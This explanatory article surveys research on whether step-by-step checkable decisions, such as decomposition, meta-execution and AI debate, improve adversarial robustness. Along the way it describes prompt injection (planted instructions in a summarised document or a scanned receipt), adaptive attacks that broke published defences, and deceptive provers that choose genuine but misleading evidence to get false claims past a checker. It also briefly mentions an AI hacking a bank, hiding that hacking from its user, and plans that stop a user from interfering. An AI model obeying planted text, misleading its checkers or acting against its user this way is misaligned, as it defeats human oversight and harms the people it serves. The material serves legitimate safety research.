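# Does making model decisions step-by-step checkable by humans improve adversarial robustness?

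## What it means to check a decision and to attack one

Adversarial robustness is how well a machine learning system keeps deciding correctly when someone is trying to make it fail. Ordinary accuracy measures how often the system is right on inputs that nobody chose to fool it. A model can correctly label almost every photograph in a test set and still mislabel most of them after an attacker makes changes that a person would not notice. Since the late 2010s, some alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems act as people intend, have proposed building systems whose decisions people can verify through a sequence of small steps or exchanges. Researchers disagree about whether this also makes the systems harder to attack, partly because they use the same words for different attackers, checkers and targets.

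### Attacks on the input

An input attack is an input that someone has deliberately altered or written to make a model decide wrongly. In the best-known example, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) shifted the pixels of a panda photograph by about the smallest step that an ordinary 8-bit image can record. The altered photograph looked the same to a person, but GoogLeNet, an image classifier from that year, labelled it a gibbon. The survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) reprints the example.

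The attack works by using the model's own training signal against it. Training minimises a cost J(θ, x, y), which grows as a model with parameters θ gives a worse answer to an input x whose correct label is y. The attacker computes how J changes with each pixel and moves every pixel a small fixed distance ε in whichever direction raises the cost:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Each change has little effect, but an image has thousands of pixels and all the changes push the same way, so their combined effect is large. The effects of random noise of the same size mostly cancel out. One network misclassified 89.4% of altered images of handwritten digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. This test used a larger ε, but the digits were still easy for people to read.

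Invisible changes are harder to make in text than in images, because readers notice a strange word sooner than a strange pixel. Small edits can still fool a model, however. *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP* (Goyal, Doddapaneni and colleagues, 2022) describes how adding full stops and spaces to words lowered the scores they received from Perspective, Google's tool for rating toxic comments.

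An attacker can target a language model that follows instructions by writing instructions for it. In a prompt injection, an outsider plants text that turns the model away from what its user wants. For example, a user might ask a model to summarise a document that contains an instruction to print one fixed phrase. The attack works if the model prints the phrase instead of the summary. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested this kind of attack with a program that put text in front of the data in each task and improved the wording using the scores it received. In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user, who is working against the model's designer.

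A claim that a system resists attack has to specify the attack. A threat model does this by stating the attacker's goal, what they know about the system, and what they can do to it. They may know every parameter of the model or see only the text it returns. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) tests web-browsing AI agents against malicious pop-ups. The weaker attacker does not know the defence and uses a fixed pop-up for each attack. The stronger attacker can query the defended agent for up to ten rounds and study its responses.

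That stronger attacker uses an adaptive attack, which is designed with knowledge of the defence and optimised against it. Nasr and colleagues argue that only adaptive attacks can show a defence to be robust. They adapted their attacks to each of twelve published defences, most of which had looked close to perfect in their original tests, and fully or substantially broke all of them. They assume that the attacker knows how the system works, which is standard in computer security. Since a checker is part of the defence, an adaptive attacker knows about the checker too.

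### A decision that someone can check

A checkable decision is one presented so that a less capable checker can tell whether it is right. For example, a company might use a model to approve expense claims. The model reads the claim, a long travel policy and the employee's card statement. If it returns only "approved", a clerk can either trust it or redo the work. The decision becomes checkable if the model must also cite the receipt behind each item, such as receipt 4 for a 38-euro taxi ride, because the clerk can then open that receipt and compare the amount and the date.

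How much the clerk learns depends on what the receipts cover. They show that someone spent the money, but not whether the dinner was for business or whether the employee already claimed the same taxi last month, so the claim can be invalid even if she checks every line correctly.

Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, analyse a similar case. A language model draws up a conference schedule and claims that it has no conflicts. The organiser lists every requirement the schedule must meet, picks one at random, and asks the model for the relevant records. If there are J requirements and at least one fails, a single check exposes the conflict with probability at least 1/J. The model's answer cannot change this probability, because the organiser compares it with fixed records.

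The guarantee is solid but can take many checks to achieve. If one of twenty requirements fails, the organiser needs 59 independent draws to bring the chance of missing the conflict below 5% (0.95 to the power 59 is about 0.049). Reading the whole list once would take about a third of the effort. Small checks save work when a bad decision leaves traces in many places, or when something directs the checker to the requirement that fails.

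A decision can also be checkable without being explained. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) use "legibility" to mean whether a checker can judge a solution correct or incorrect, regardless of how the model arrived at it. The clerk who has looked at receipt 4 knows what the taxi cost, but not whether the model consulted that receipt before approving the claim.

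### Who attacks, and what has to hold

Two kinds of adversary can attack the expense system. One is an outsider who alters the input, for example by retouching a scanned receipt so that the model misreads the total, or by adding a line of faint type that tells the model to approve. The other is a deceptive prover, a person or model that supplies misleading evidence or reasoning to get a wrong answer accepted. A deceptive prover may leave the input unchanged and never state anything false, for example by citing the hotel invoice and leaving out the refund. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes an experiment in which a judge program had to recognise a handwritten digit from a few pixels that two players revealed to it. The players could not misreport a pixel, but a dishonest player could choose which genuine pixels to show, and convincing the judge that a 5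 was an 8 was particularly easy.

A model can behave this way without anything like a motive. If training rewards it for getting past a checker, it also rewards whatever misleads the checker. FAR.AI, an AI safety research nonprofit, makes this point in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) about every scheme in which one system's feedback trains another.

An outsider can also corrupt the evidence that reaches the checker. McCoppin, Kennedy and colleagues (2023) point out in *Overcoming Adversarial Attacks for Human-in-the-Loop Applications* that image analysts generally cannot see when someone has tampered with a picture. Analysts therefore rely on explanation maps, overlays that mark the regions a classifier focused on. The same tampering that fools the classifier can also make the map look normal.

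"Robust" can then describe the model that decides, the checker, or the two together. The model is robust if it reads the retouched receipt correctly. The clerk is robust if she turns down a bad claim no matter how the model presents it. The pair is robust if bad claims rarely get paid, which can be true even if the model misreads every retouched receipt, as long as the clerk catches the results. But her checks don't stop an attacker who only wants to delay colleagues' reimbursements. If he can make the model attach the wrong receipts to honest claims, the clerk will send those back too.

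Evidence about one of these targets does not necessarily apply to another. Kirchner and colleagues report that their training made a verifier model harder to fool with wrong solutions, but this does not show whether the model that writes the solutions could handle a doctored question.

It also matters whether checking happens during training or while the model is in use. Irving and colleagues want people to judge exchanges between models during training. The trained model can then answer without an exchange, so an outsider who attacks it faces only the behavior it learned from that checking, not a checker. *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) describes a trained model that must prove each answer it gives to a fixed checking program.

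During training, the checker faces an optimiser that tries thousands of variations and keeps the ones that pass, so the checker's mistakes become part of the model. FAR.AI considers a single final check harder to exploit, because the model gets no trial and error and may know little about the tests. Checking every decision in use takes effort each time, and an outsider who can keep submitting claims can learn what the checker lets through.

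### Completeness, soundness and averages

Theoretical computer science has precise terms for this kind of arrangement from the study of interactive proofs, which Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff introduced, as *Formal Verification of the Sumcheck Protocol* (2024) recounts. A prover, which may be very powerful and need not be trusted, argues for an answer. A less capable but trusted verifier accepts or rejects it. Completeness means that the verifier accepts correct answers when the prover supports them properly. Soundness means that the verifier rejects wrong answers however the prover argues for them. Either property is trivial to get without the other, since a verifier that accepts every answer is complete and one that rejects every answer is sound.

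Soundness is a demanding standard. In the definition that Amit and colleagues use, the probability of accepting a wrong answer must stay below a fixed limit, the soundness error, for every question and every prover, even one that has read the verifier's specification and has unlimited computing power. Such verifiers exist for certain computational tasks. *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework* (2026) lists six families of tasks with soundness errors below 2⁻²³, or roughly one in eight million.

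Nobody can write a proof of that kind for a clerk or a language model. Kirchner and colleagues require only that the verifier seldom accept wrong solutions from a limited set of attacks, made by provers of the same general type as the honest one. *Trust but Verify* (2026), in which one language model questions another, warns that a model acting as verifier may reject good arguments and miss flawed ones near the limit of its competence. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, the verifier's accuracy fell to near chance.

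Zhang and colleagues recover a guarantee for human checkers if someone can say how reliable the person is on each check, whatever the model answers. Their analysis also shows that each extra check guards against false claims but gives a true claim another chance to fail. If a clerk wrongly rejected 2% of good items (an invented figure) and her errors were independent, she would turn away about a third of honest claims that contain twenty items.

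People usually know only a checker's average accuracy, which is much weaker than a guarantee for each input. Amit and colleagues describe a student, Bob, who asks a language model an algebra question and gets the answer 42. He knows that the model scores 90% on algebra benchmarks, but that is an average over many questions and doesn't guarantee that this answer is correct. An attacker makes the problem worse, because they can look for questions the model gets wrong.

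In an invented example, an attack makes the expense model wrongly approve 400 of 1,000 attacked claims. The checker misses 10% of the model's ordinary errors, so if the errors under attack resemble ordinary ones, 40 bad claims (4%) get through. If the attacker also optimises against the checker, and the checker then misses 80% of the errors, 320 (32%) get through.

The same checker saw a different selection of errors in each case, and its 10% miss rate held only for errors that nobody had selected. This weakness would not show up in normal business, where, with 2% of approvals wrong and no good claim turned away, the checker would reach the right verdict 99.8% of the time. The checker still helps under the optimised attack, since 400 bad claims would have gone through without it. A real attacker might also have to accept a lower success rate against the model in order to fool the checker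 too, whereas the example keeps the model's error rate at 40%.

A soundness error of 10%, by contrast, would hold for errors of every kind, so on average at most 40 of the 400 would get through. Even if an attack fooled the model every time, the average would be at most 100 in 1,000. Checking appeals to its supporters because a sound verifier limits the damage even if the model is no harder to fool. Much of the dispute is about whether people or trained models can come close to soundness.

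### Four positions

Proposals for checkable decisions grew out of a concern separate from adversarial robustness, which was how people can supervise models more capable than themselves. Irving and colleagues write that they did not design debate to solve robustness problems. Four positions have emerged on whether checkable decisions help against attacks.

Supporters of decomposition argue that a hard decision becomes safer when people split it into pieces that a person or a modest model can handle reliably, then combine the results. Supporters of debate propose having two models argue before a human judge, on the theory that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Critics, including FAR.AI, reply that the checker is another system an attacker can exploit. Others favor adversarial training, which means using people or programs to find inputs on which a model fails, then training the model to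 handle them correctly.

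## The case for splitting decisions into pieces small enough to be safe

Paul Christiano, one of the researchers who proposed debate, developed the main argument that decomposition can protect a system against attack. He began in 2016 with the observation that some inputs make a human judge behave badly, whether through trickery, threats or a fault in the software she works with. A model trained to imitate her judgement or win her approval will tend to fail on the same inputs.

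Adding more judges does not protect against an argument that would fool all of them. Suppose each of several people has a one-in-a-million chance of sabotaging the work on any given day. They are unlikely to do it on the same day, so a group that acts only on majority decisions is far more reliable than any member. But an argument that persuades one person to sabotage the work will also persuade nine exact copies of her, and the majority will then vote for sabotage. Christiano calls reducing chance failures "reliability amplification." He uses "security amplification" to mean building a group of agents that is harder for an attacker to fool than any one of its members.

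Christiano measures security by how hard it is to find an input on which an agent behaves badly. A group of agents may take a day over a question that one agent answers in a second. Developers then train a fast model to reproduce the group's answers, which Christiano calls distillation, and build the next group from copies of that model. He wants each round of this process to multiply the attacker's work. If each round doubled it, ten rounds would increase it about a thousandfold.

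*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes a related loop, iterated amplification, for training models on tasks too complicated for a person to judge. The method builds a training signal by combining solutions to easier subproblems. Greater ability does not guarantee greater security, since a group could solve harder problems than its members can and still be just as easy to fool.

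### How a group can parse a sentence that nobody reads

Christiano proposes meta-execution, a method in which no participant sees the whole input. The participants are copies of one agent, which could be a person or a model, but they are easiest to picture as people in separate rooms exchanging written messages. A message contains text and pointers, which are labels for other messages that the reader has not opened. A participant can open a pointer, start a new copy, question a copy and read its reply, or finish by answering whoever asked. Each action uses part of a fixed budget.

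Wei Dai, a cryptographer who writes about AI alignment, asked for a worked example. He chose a sentence whose subject is "Some of the undisciplined children in his class" and whose predicate is "couldn't sit still for more than a few seconds at a time". Christiano's outline goes roughly like this:

1. The first participant receives a question about the meaning of "the sentence with list of words [X]". She leaves the pointer X closed. There are 19 places to cut a list of 20 words in two, and for each cut she asks other participants what the two halves could mean and how plausible each meaning is.
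2. One of those cuts falls between the subject and the predicate. The participant who handles the subject has a list of eight words behind a pointer and divides it again. This continues until someone holds a piece small enough to answer directly, such as the single word "class".
3. The answers come back as descriptions. The person who joins the two halves learns that one is a noun phrase referring to certain people and the other is a verb phrase giving its subject a certain property. She replies that the whole probably asserts that those people have that property.
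4. The first participant compares the plausibility of the candidate readings and returns the best one.

The sentence can also mean that the children merely tended to be unable to sit still. Christiano missed this reading in his outline. He thought finding it would take a much deeper tree of questions or a search through a large database. He did not work out the whole tree because its size grows exponentially.

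In the expense system, this might help against the faint line of type instructing the model to approve a claim. One participant reads the line and reports that the receipt contains an instruction to the reader. The participant who decides the claim sees only this report, so the attacker can influence her only through what other participants pass on, and they try to write messages she can handle safely. The defence still depends on the first participant not obeying the line.

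### The complexity argument

Whether she obeys it depends on whether a piece that small can carry an attack. Christiano approaches this by measuring the complexity of a question by how unlikely it is to come up. Imagine a well-meaning person who produces questions at random by many methods. Half the time, she picks a random question and then takes one of the subquestions that arise in answering it. If µ(Q) is the probability that she produces the question Q, then its complexity is

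k(Q) = −log µ(Q)

With logarithms to base 2, complexity is measured in bits, and each extra bit means a question is half as likely. A question she would produce once in a million tries has a complexity of about 20 bits.

Let k_A be the complexity of the simplest attack that works on one person, and k₀ the level below which questions are too simple to split further. If k_A is greater than k₀, the group can split any question complex enough to be an attack until every piece has complexity below k_A, so no participant ever sees an attack. Suppose, for illustration, that k_A is 40 bits and k₀ is 25. People would then see a manipulative 300-bit essay only in harmless pieces of less than 40 bits. If k₀ were 50 instead, a 45-bit attack would be too simple to split, and someone might have to read all of it.

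This requires each piece to be simpler than the question it came from. A subquestion Q′ can arise from many parent questions Qᵢ. For example, "When did this happen?" comes up whether someone asks if an event helped cause the Great Depression or if it resulted from the Spanish flu. If each parent has N subquestions, then

µ(Q′) > Σ µ(Qᵢ) / 2N

The 2 appears because the random questioner takes a subquestion only half the time, and the N because she picks one of N subquestions. So Q′ is simpler than its actual parent Q as long as Q has at most 1/(2N) of the total probability of all possible parents.

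With 16 subquestions, that share is 1/32, or 2⁻⁵, so each subquestion must omit about 5 bits of information about the original. Someone who saw only the subquestion would have to choose among at least 32 equally likely parents. A subquestion with 1,024 equally likely parents would meet this requirement. A subquestion that quotes a manipulative essay in full and asks whether it is right fails, because anyone who reads it can guess the parent.

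Christiano also estimated how complex an attack on a person would have to be. Someone who writes a question every 30 seconds, 40 hours a week, produces about 200,000 a year, so ten people produce two million. He guessed that deliberately looking for attacks would find them ten to a thousand times as often as random sampling. A year of the ten people's work would then be equivalent to testing between 20 million and 2 billion random questions, and he concluded that developers could test whether 100 million (10⁸) random questions contain an attack. He would be surprised if such a search found one that worked on a careful person who knew the risks. He felt fairly safe relying on 10⁸ questions and quite unsafe with 10³⁰, and did not know where in between attacks would appear.

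In bits, those two numbers are about 27 and 100. If testers drew 100 million questions at random and found no attack, they could be 95% confident that fewer than about 3 in 100 million questions are attacks, which would mean that no single attack is simpler than about 25 bits. This assumes that testers recognise an attack when they see one, which is hardest when the deception works well.

The measure is also weak against an adaptive attack, because it reflects how long an attacker would have to sample random questions to find one that works. An attacker who understands the target can write a very unlikely question directly, so raising k_A does not necessarily increase the attacker's work by the same amount. Christiano wrote that this could not be the right definition and that he expected to find a better one.

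### Three attacks on the group

Christiano considered whether meta-execution would deal with three hypothetical weaknesses. He admitted that he could not argue convincingly that it would deal with any of them, only that it plausibly might.

In the first, an agent fails badly whenever it reads the phrase "not playing solitaire", and nobody knows this. An attacker can put the phrase in the input, but none of the participants has to read it, because they see separate words or descriptions of meanings. They might still write the phrase in their messages by accident. Christiano suggests that they vary their wording at random, which makes it hard for an attacker to force any particular unusual phrase to appear. Repeated runs can deal with the occasional accident. If the trigger were as common as "one more", the agent would fail in ordinary use, and Christiano thinks it fair to give up on such an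 agent.

This is the easiest case for decomposition, because the attack depends on exact wording, which splitting breaks up. An unreasonably compelling argument is harder, because it might mislead people in any wording. The group would have to assess it abstractly, by asking whether a conclusion [x] follows from premises [a] and [b] without unpacking them all at once. Christiano's test is whether a person who fully understood how she came to be convinced would agree that she should have been. If she would not agree, one of the steps may be wrong, and the group can split that step further. She may also have misjudged whether the steps add up, and then someone has to inspect an abstract account of her evaluation, and perhaps an account of that inspection.

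An attacker could defeat all of these safeguards with an argument that stays convincing at every level of inspection, which Christiano calls a fixed point. Further rounds of amplification would not help, because an attack would never be harder than finding that one argument. He had trouble imagining a plausible example, and he was unsure whether to call it an attack because the person would endorse her reasons at each level. But if the conclusion is false, soundness has failed, however good the reasons looked.

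His last case is a faulty intuition. People can answer some questions in twenty seconds without being able to say how, so there is no explicit reasoning to split into pieces. For example, a thought experiment about simulations and torture might make someone panic and answer irrationally. The group can ask the question again with the details changed, look for general reasons to distrust intuition in such cases, and treat her reaction as one piece of evidence among several. These measures help when one wording causes the problem, but if the intuition is wrong about every version of the question, each copy gives the same wrong answer, just as every copy fell for the argument for sabotage. Christiano replied that if no such test exposes a problem, it is unclear why anyone should call the intuition a vulnerability, but someone who knows the right answer by other means would have a reason to call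 it one.

### What small pieces leave out

William Saunders, an alignment researcher, pointed out that people were using one name for two schemes. In one, a high-bandwidth overseer spends between fifteen minutes and a day on a task, reads as much of it as she can and delegates the rest. In the other, a low-bandwidth overseer sees only inputs from a set small enough for people to verify that none of them is an attack. Christiano's security argument depends on the low-bandwidth version, because if participants can send one another long messages, a corrupted one can pass the attack on to the rest.

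The restriction is severe. Saunders estimated that 10⁸ possible inputs correspond to about ten words of typical English, or two words chosen freely from a vocabulary of 10,000, and that even 10³⁰ inputs correspond to only about 38 words of typical English. Because the set is finite, developers could record the overseer's answer to every input and replace her with a lookup table. Saunders concluded that anyone who doubts that many copies of a lookup table could do a task should also doubt that a low-bandwidth group could. People would have to work out explicitly how to reason before a model could learn it from them, and he became more nervous about whether the approach would work.

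Splitting tasks can lose abilities, as Dai's translation example shows. A person who has learned French from many examples may be able to use that knowledge only by reading a whole sentence and seeing what translation comes to mind. If nobody is allowed to read the whole sentence, the group cannot use that knowledge. Christiano proposed splitting tasks anyway, though he said this would leave an "impoverished overseer" able to answer only the billion most common queries. After enough rounds, the group might know no French and could only suggest consulting a dictionary. Christiano hoped the group could regain such abilities by learning from outside sources.

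Christiano also thought that small pieces could accomplish more than they seem to. In three rounds of an informal game, two players argued about what an image showed. One might say that it was a cat because it had pointed ears, then defend that with claims about lines and angles, until the judge could settle the dispute by looking at a single pixel. Christiano believed that an honest player could win quite easily. However, three informal rounds are weak evidence, and in the digit experiment by Irving and colleagues, a dishonest player could mislead the judge with genuine pixels.

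Dai extended his objection from translation to helpfulness in *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* (2018). Corrigibility here means roughly being helpful to the user and keeping the user in control. People may be no better at explaining how they do this than how they translate. Dai expected a system built from small pieces to take requests too literally and miss ambiguities. Learning from outside experts would raise the same problem, because large pieces of input might corrupt the expert, while small ones would leave out much of what she knows.

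In the discussion under the essay, a commenter suggested that overseers with more information might be competent but open to corruption, while heavily restricted ones might be safe but incompetent. It was an open question whether a level of restriction in between would work. Christiano answered part of Dai's objection by narrowing what counts as a failure. Dai had imagined an AI that is told to make money and hacks a bank, not knowing that the user would object. Christiano called this incompetence. He wanted to rule out a system that works against its user, for example by hiding the hacking so that the user will not correct it.

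Adversarial robustness requires more than participants who are all trying to help. An outsider who gets an overly literal system to misread an invoice has still succeeded.

### Mistakes in the splitting itself

The complexity argument also assumes that a group behaves well if all its members do. Christiano considered this an open problem. In his example, a group first asks "What does the user want?" and then "What behavior is best according to those values?" Both questions look innocent, but the answer to the first only approximates what the user wants, and the group then pursues it as if it were exact. The best plan for satisfying those approximate values might include stopping the user from interfering. Christiano recommended asking what to do given a best guess about the user's values, which leaves room to check with the user.

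In the expense system, a group might give each claim to a different participant. If an employee claims the same taxi ride in March and April, each participant sees a valid receipt and approves it. The employee hasn't deceived either participant about the receipt they saw, so testing each participant on millions of small questions would not reveal the problem. Whoever designs the split has to think of comparing the two months.

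Such mistakes may also be hard to repair. Dai compared decomposition to programming, where a person debugging translation software can see that an intermediate result makes no sense. Participants who see only fragments cannot do this, and the number of subquestions grows exponentially. Someone else in the exchange suggested starting from the correct final answer and working backwards, asking at each level which smaller answer should change. Dai doubted that this would work when several different changes could explain the same error. Rerunning the group with different random choices would not help if all the participants shared a mistaken idea about language.

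### Attacks that splitting would leave in place

Christiano limited his claim to vulnerabilities that a model inherits from people. Security amplification does not remove the ones that training introduces. The altered panda photograph exploits a vulnerability introduced by training, since people still see a panda. Christiano's estimate that 100 million questions might contain no attack was also about a careful human, and a language model in the same role could have much simpler weaknesses.

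He also excluded the threat to an overseer from the model she is training. Security amplification cannot by itself protect her from that model, because distillation already depends on her ability to judge its answers. It therefore offers no direct defence against a deceptive prover during training.

Christiano later added a note to his original proposal, saying that he still found the basic approach plausible but that it was "now clear that meta-execution on its own can't work". He did not explain why there, but in his exchange with Dai he had conceded that some problems can only be solved by trial and error, such as predicting the output of a random circuit hidden in a box. He had also warned that searching for decompositions that happen to work would bring back the usual problems of machine learning, since the group would then be relying on a process whose steps nobody had designed or understood.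 Interest in the proposal faded, and a forum reader who later searched for either "security amplification" or "meta-execution" found one passing mention in three years.

### Experiments on decomposition

None of the published experiments by Ought or EleutherAI on decomposition measured security. That would require sending the same attacks to a single person who sees everything and to a group whose members see only pieces, then comparing how hard each is to fool. Christiano suggested a related test of whether a group of people could make decisions without any of them encountering a chosen simple idea, even when an attacker tried to introduce it. His trials of meta-execution made him more optimistic, but he reported only an impression.

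Most experiments tested whether decomposition works at all. *Factored Cognition*, a project page from the research nonprofit Ought, lists one in which people collaborated on programming puzzles. EleutherAI, an open research group, used decomposition to help the language model GPT-3 with arithmetic tasks it could not otherwise solve. Both experiments measured ability without an attacker involved.

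Ought came closer to testing adversarial robustness when it added dishonest experts. In its 2019 design, a judge who could read at most 650 characters had to decide which of two experts was giving an honest answer about a longer text. The judge could ask up to six questions, and different judges then assessed the experts' answers to those questions in the same way. The experts could not misquote the text.

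*Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (Ought, 2020) describes a later experiment that used 49 claims about film reviews by Roger Ebert, 24 true and 25 false. An expert who had read the whole review supported each claim with subclaims and quotations. When the claim was false, this expert was in effect a deceptive prover. A second expert added quotations as rebuttals. Each judge was meant to see only one step of the argument, and the group accepted a claim only if the judges found every step likely to be valid. People shown no evidence did no better than chance at telling true claims from false ones.

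With the best settings, which Ought chose after seeing the results, the group accepted only 1 of the 25 false claims, but only 10 of the 24 true ones. When Ought instead required the 25th percentile of the judges' ratings for each step to exceed 50%, the group accepted 9 of the false claims. The estimated soundness error, the share of false claims accepted, is 4% or 36% depending on how the judges' ratings are combined. With only 25 false claims tested, the 4% estimate is compatible with a true rate of about 20%.

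The false claims that succeeded show how splitting can help a deceptive prover. One claim was that a film featured high-school activists, and the supporting quotations called them "kids" and "brats". The full review, which the experts read but the judges did not, made clear that they were immature adults. The evidence for this was spread across the text, and a rebuttal had room for only about 200 characters. Ought describes the general pattern as a quotation that makes a claim look more than 60% likely by itself but less than 10% likely in context.

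In eight of the nine cases, judges also failed to notice that key evidence was missing. One argument was that a reviewer was glad to see a film's political message spread despite a ban in China. The subclaims established that the film was political and that the reviewer was excited about its spread, but he was excited because of the film's artistic treatment of history. The rebutter could not point out this gap, because the rules allowed only quotations and no sentence in the review stated what the argument had left out.

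Ought proposed letting rebutters explain such gaps and breaking the arguments into simpler steps, but had not tested either change. In the experiment, arguments with an extra layer of subclaims did not do clearly better than those that went straight from quotations to the claim, even though some judges of the longer arguments had more text to read.

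## The case for letting two models argue before a judge

In Ought's experiment, the expert defending a false claim chose most of the evidence the judges saw, and the opponent could add only a few quotations. Debate gives a larger role to the opponent, which can attack whichever part of an argument looks weakest. The method grew out of work on splitting questions into smaller ones. "Debate became a variant of that scheme," Irving told Quanta Magazine, since a series of arguments and replies also breaks a large question into parts that someone can judge.

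### How the game works

The basic version that Irving and colleagues describe has two models, a question and a human judge:

1. Both models see the question, and each states an answer. They may give the same one.
2. The models take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
3. The judge reads the exchange and decides which model gave the most true and useful information.
4. Training rewards each model for winning, and one model's gain is the other's loss.

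Suppose someone asks where to go on holiday. One model proposes Alaska and the other proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. The first replies that the user's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge might have felt sure of a wrong verdict after any of these statements, so the exchange continues until one model has no reply left that it predicts will change her mind.

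The proposal rests on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, a model that lies will usually lose to one that exposes the lie, and training will push both models towards honesty. Irving and colleagues say that only experiments can show whether the claim holds in a given setting.

Debate would protect the judge from a deceptive prover by giving the prover an informed opponent. In the expense system, a clerk who checks the hotel invoice would find nothing wrong, but a second model could show her the refund that the first model left out. She would then only have to recognise the problem, which is easier than finding it.

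### Why one line of argument can be enough

The full justification for an answer may be an enormous tree of arguments, replies and replies to those replies. A debate follows a single path through it. Irving and colleagues compare debate to the board game Go, where a novice cannot tell whether an expert's move is good but can count the score when two experts finish a game. If both experts played as well as possible, the loser had no better move at any point, so the result of one game is evidence about all the games they could have played.

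The judge has to enforce unusual rules to keep the debate on one line of argument. A model that abandons its answer loses, so the first model can't respond to the point about expedited passports by proposing Hawaii. A model also loses if one of its points is refuted, even if it made several others. Irving and colleagues warn that people may find this unintuitive and keep believing an emotionally convincing point after seeing the same model refuted on another.

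Counting prime numbers shows how much work the single path can save. There are six primes below 16 (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). Suppose one model, the claimant, says there are seven. It must give a count for each half of the range, and the two counts must add up to seven, so at least one is false. The other model, the challenger, chooses the half it disputes. The claimant then splits that half in the same way:

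| Range in dispute | Claimed primes | Actual primes | Claimant's split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 15 | 7 | 6 | 4 in 0–7, 3 in 8–15 |
| 8 to 15 | 3 | 2 | 1 in 8–11, 2 in 12–15 |
| 12 to 15 | 2 | 1 | 1 in 12–13, 1 in 14–15 |
| 14 to 15 | 1 | 0 | 14 is not prime, 15 is |

The challenger disputes the claim about 15. The judge sees that 15 is 3 × 5, so the claimant loses. The judge has added a few small numbers and tested one number for primality, without counting any primes herself. Each round halves the range, so 30 rounds would be enough for all the numbers below about a billion. A claimant that gives the true total can give true counts in every round, and it will pass the final check whichever counts the challenger disputes.

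Irving and colleagues generalise this by replacing the judge with a program H that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of its input. With a question q and alternating statements x₀, x₁, x₂ and so on, the claimant can win if

∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = 1

In words, there is an opening statement, and then an answer to whatever the challenger replies at each turn, that leads H to accept. A judge who looks at one model's evidence without hearing a challenger can settle only problems in NP, the class whose "yes" answers have evidence that is quick to check. If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of all problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Computer scientists generally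 believe PSPACE is much larger than NP.

The result assumes that both models play perfectly and have unlimited computing power. It also assumes that the designer can choose a suitable judge program for each problem and that this program never misjudges the final statement. Irving and colleagues present the theorem as an analogy and do not expect real systems to solve every problem in PSPACE.

Debate also provides weaker soundness than an interactive proof, where the verifier's own checks catch a false claim, because the judge depends on the challenger to find the error. If the challenger had disputed the range from 0 to 7, where the claimant's count was correct, the false total would have gone undetected. To choose the right half of a large range, the challenger may have to count the primes in it. If both debaters are copies of one model with the same blind spot, neither may notice an error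 that an attacker has planted.

### The experiment with handwritten digits

Irving and colleagues ran their digit experiment on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They trained a small neural network to recognise a digit from a few randomly chosen pixels of the pen stroke, then used it unchanged as the judge. It was right 59.4% of the time with six random pixels and 48.2% with four.

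In the debates, two players saw the whole image, while the judge saw only the pixels they revealed. One player argued for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one. They took turns revealing genuine pixels, three each in the six-pixel game. The judge then compared its scores for the two claimed digits, and the higher score won. The players chose their pixels with a search program that had full access to the judge and simulated 10,000 continuations before every move. For each image, the liar tried all nine wrong digits, and Irving and colleagues counted the debate as a loss for the honest player if any of them won.

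They also ran a harder version in which the liar did not have to name a digit in advance. The judge chose among all ten digits, and the liar won if the judge chose any wrong one. The table gives the judge's accuracy, averaged over which debater moved first.

| Pixels shown | Random pixels | Debate, liar not committed | Debate, liar committed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

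Choosing pixels competitively raised accuracy by 11.5 points with four pixels and 15 points with six. The rest of the improvement came from making the liar commit to one claim. Without that commitment, the liar could change its claim during the game, and an honest player who moved first in the four-pixel game won only 51.0% of the time.

The committed debates were quite resistant to misleading selection of evidence. The liar could rehearse against the exact judge it would face, so this was an adaptive attack by a deceptive prover, although the honest player could rehearse too. Most of the lies that still worked involved the digits 8 and 9. Irving and colleagues suspect this is because players could reveal only pixels that were part of the pen stroke. An honest player able to reveal blank areas could have proved that a digit was not an 8 by pointing to a gap where an 8 would have ink.

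The experiment provides no evidence about altered images, because nobody changed the pictures before the players saw them. If an attacker had shifted the pixels as in the panda photograph, the rule against misreporting would only have ensured that the judge saw the shifted values. Irving and colleagues also told the honest player the right answer, but a real model would have to work out the digit itself. If it misclassified the altered image, it could argue honestly for the wrong digit, and a second copy would probably agree.

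### Human judges in text debates

Irving and colleagues worried that people would keep their existing beliefs whatever the models argued. In an early test of text debate in 2022, Parrish and colleagues had people debate reading-comprehension questions for one or two turns, and the judges did not become significantly more accurate (recounted in Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*).

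Longer exchanges worked better. For *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael, Mahdi and colleagues recruited 19 people, most of them from New York University's debate team, to argue and judge. The questions were about science-fiction stories of roughly 28,000 characters, which the judge had not read. One debater defended the right answer and the other a wrong one. Each could write up to 750 characters a turn, including 250 characters of quotation that the software marked as genuine. The judge could question them and chose when to stop, but lost points for each extra round.

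For comparison, the same people took part in "consultancies", where the judge questioned a single expert who defended the wrong answer half the time. Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies. Every debate had one debater defending a wrong answer, and that debater won 16% of the time. A human consultant defending a wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time.

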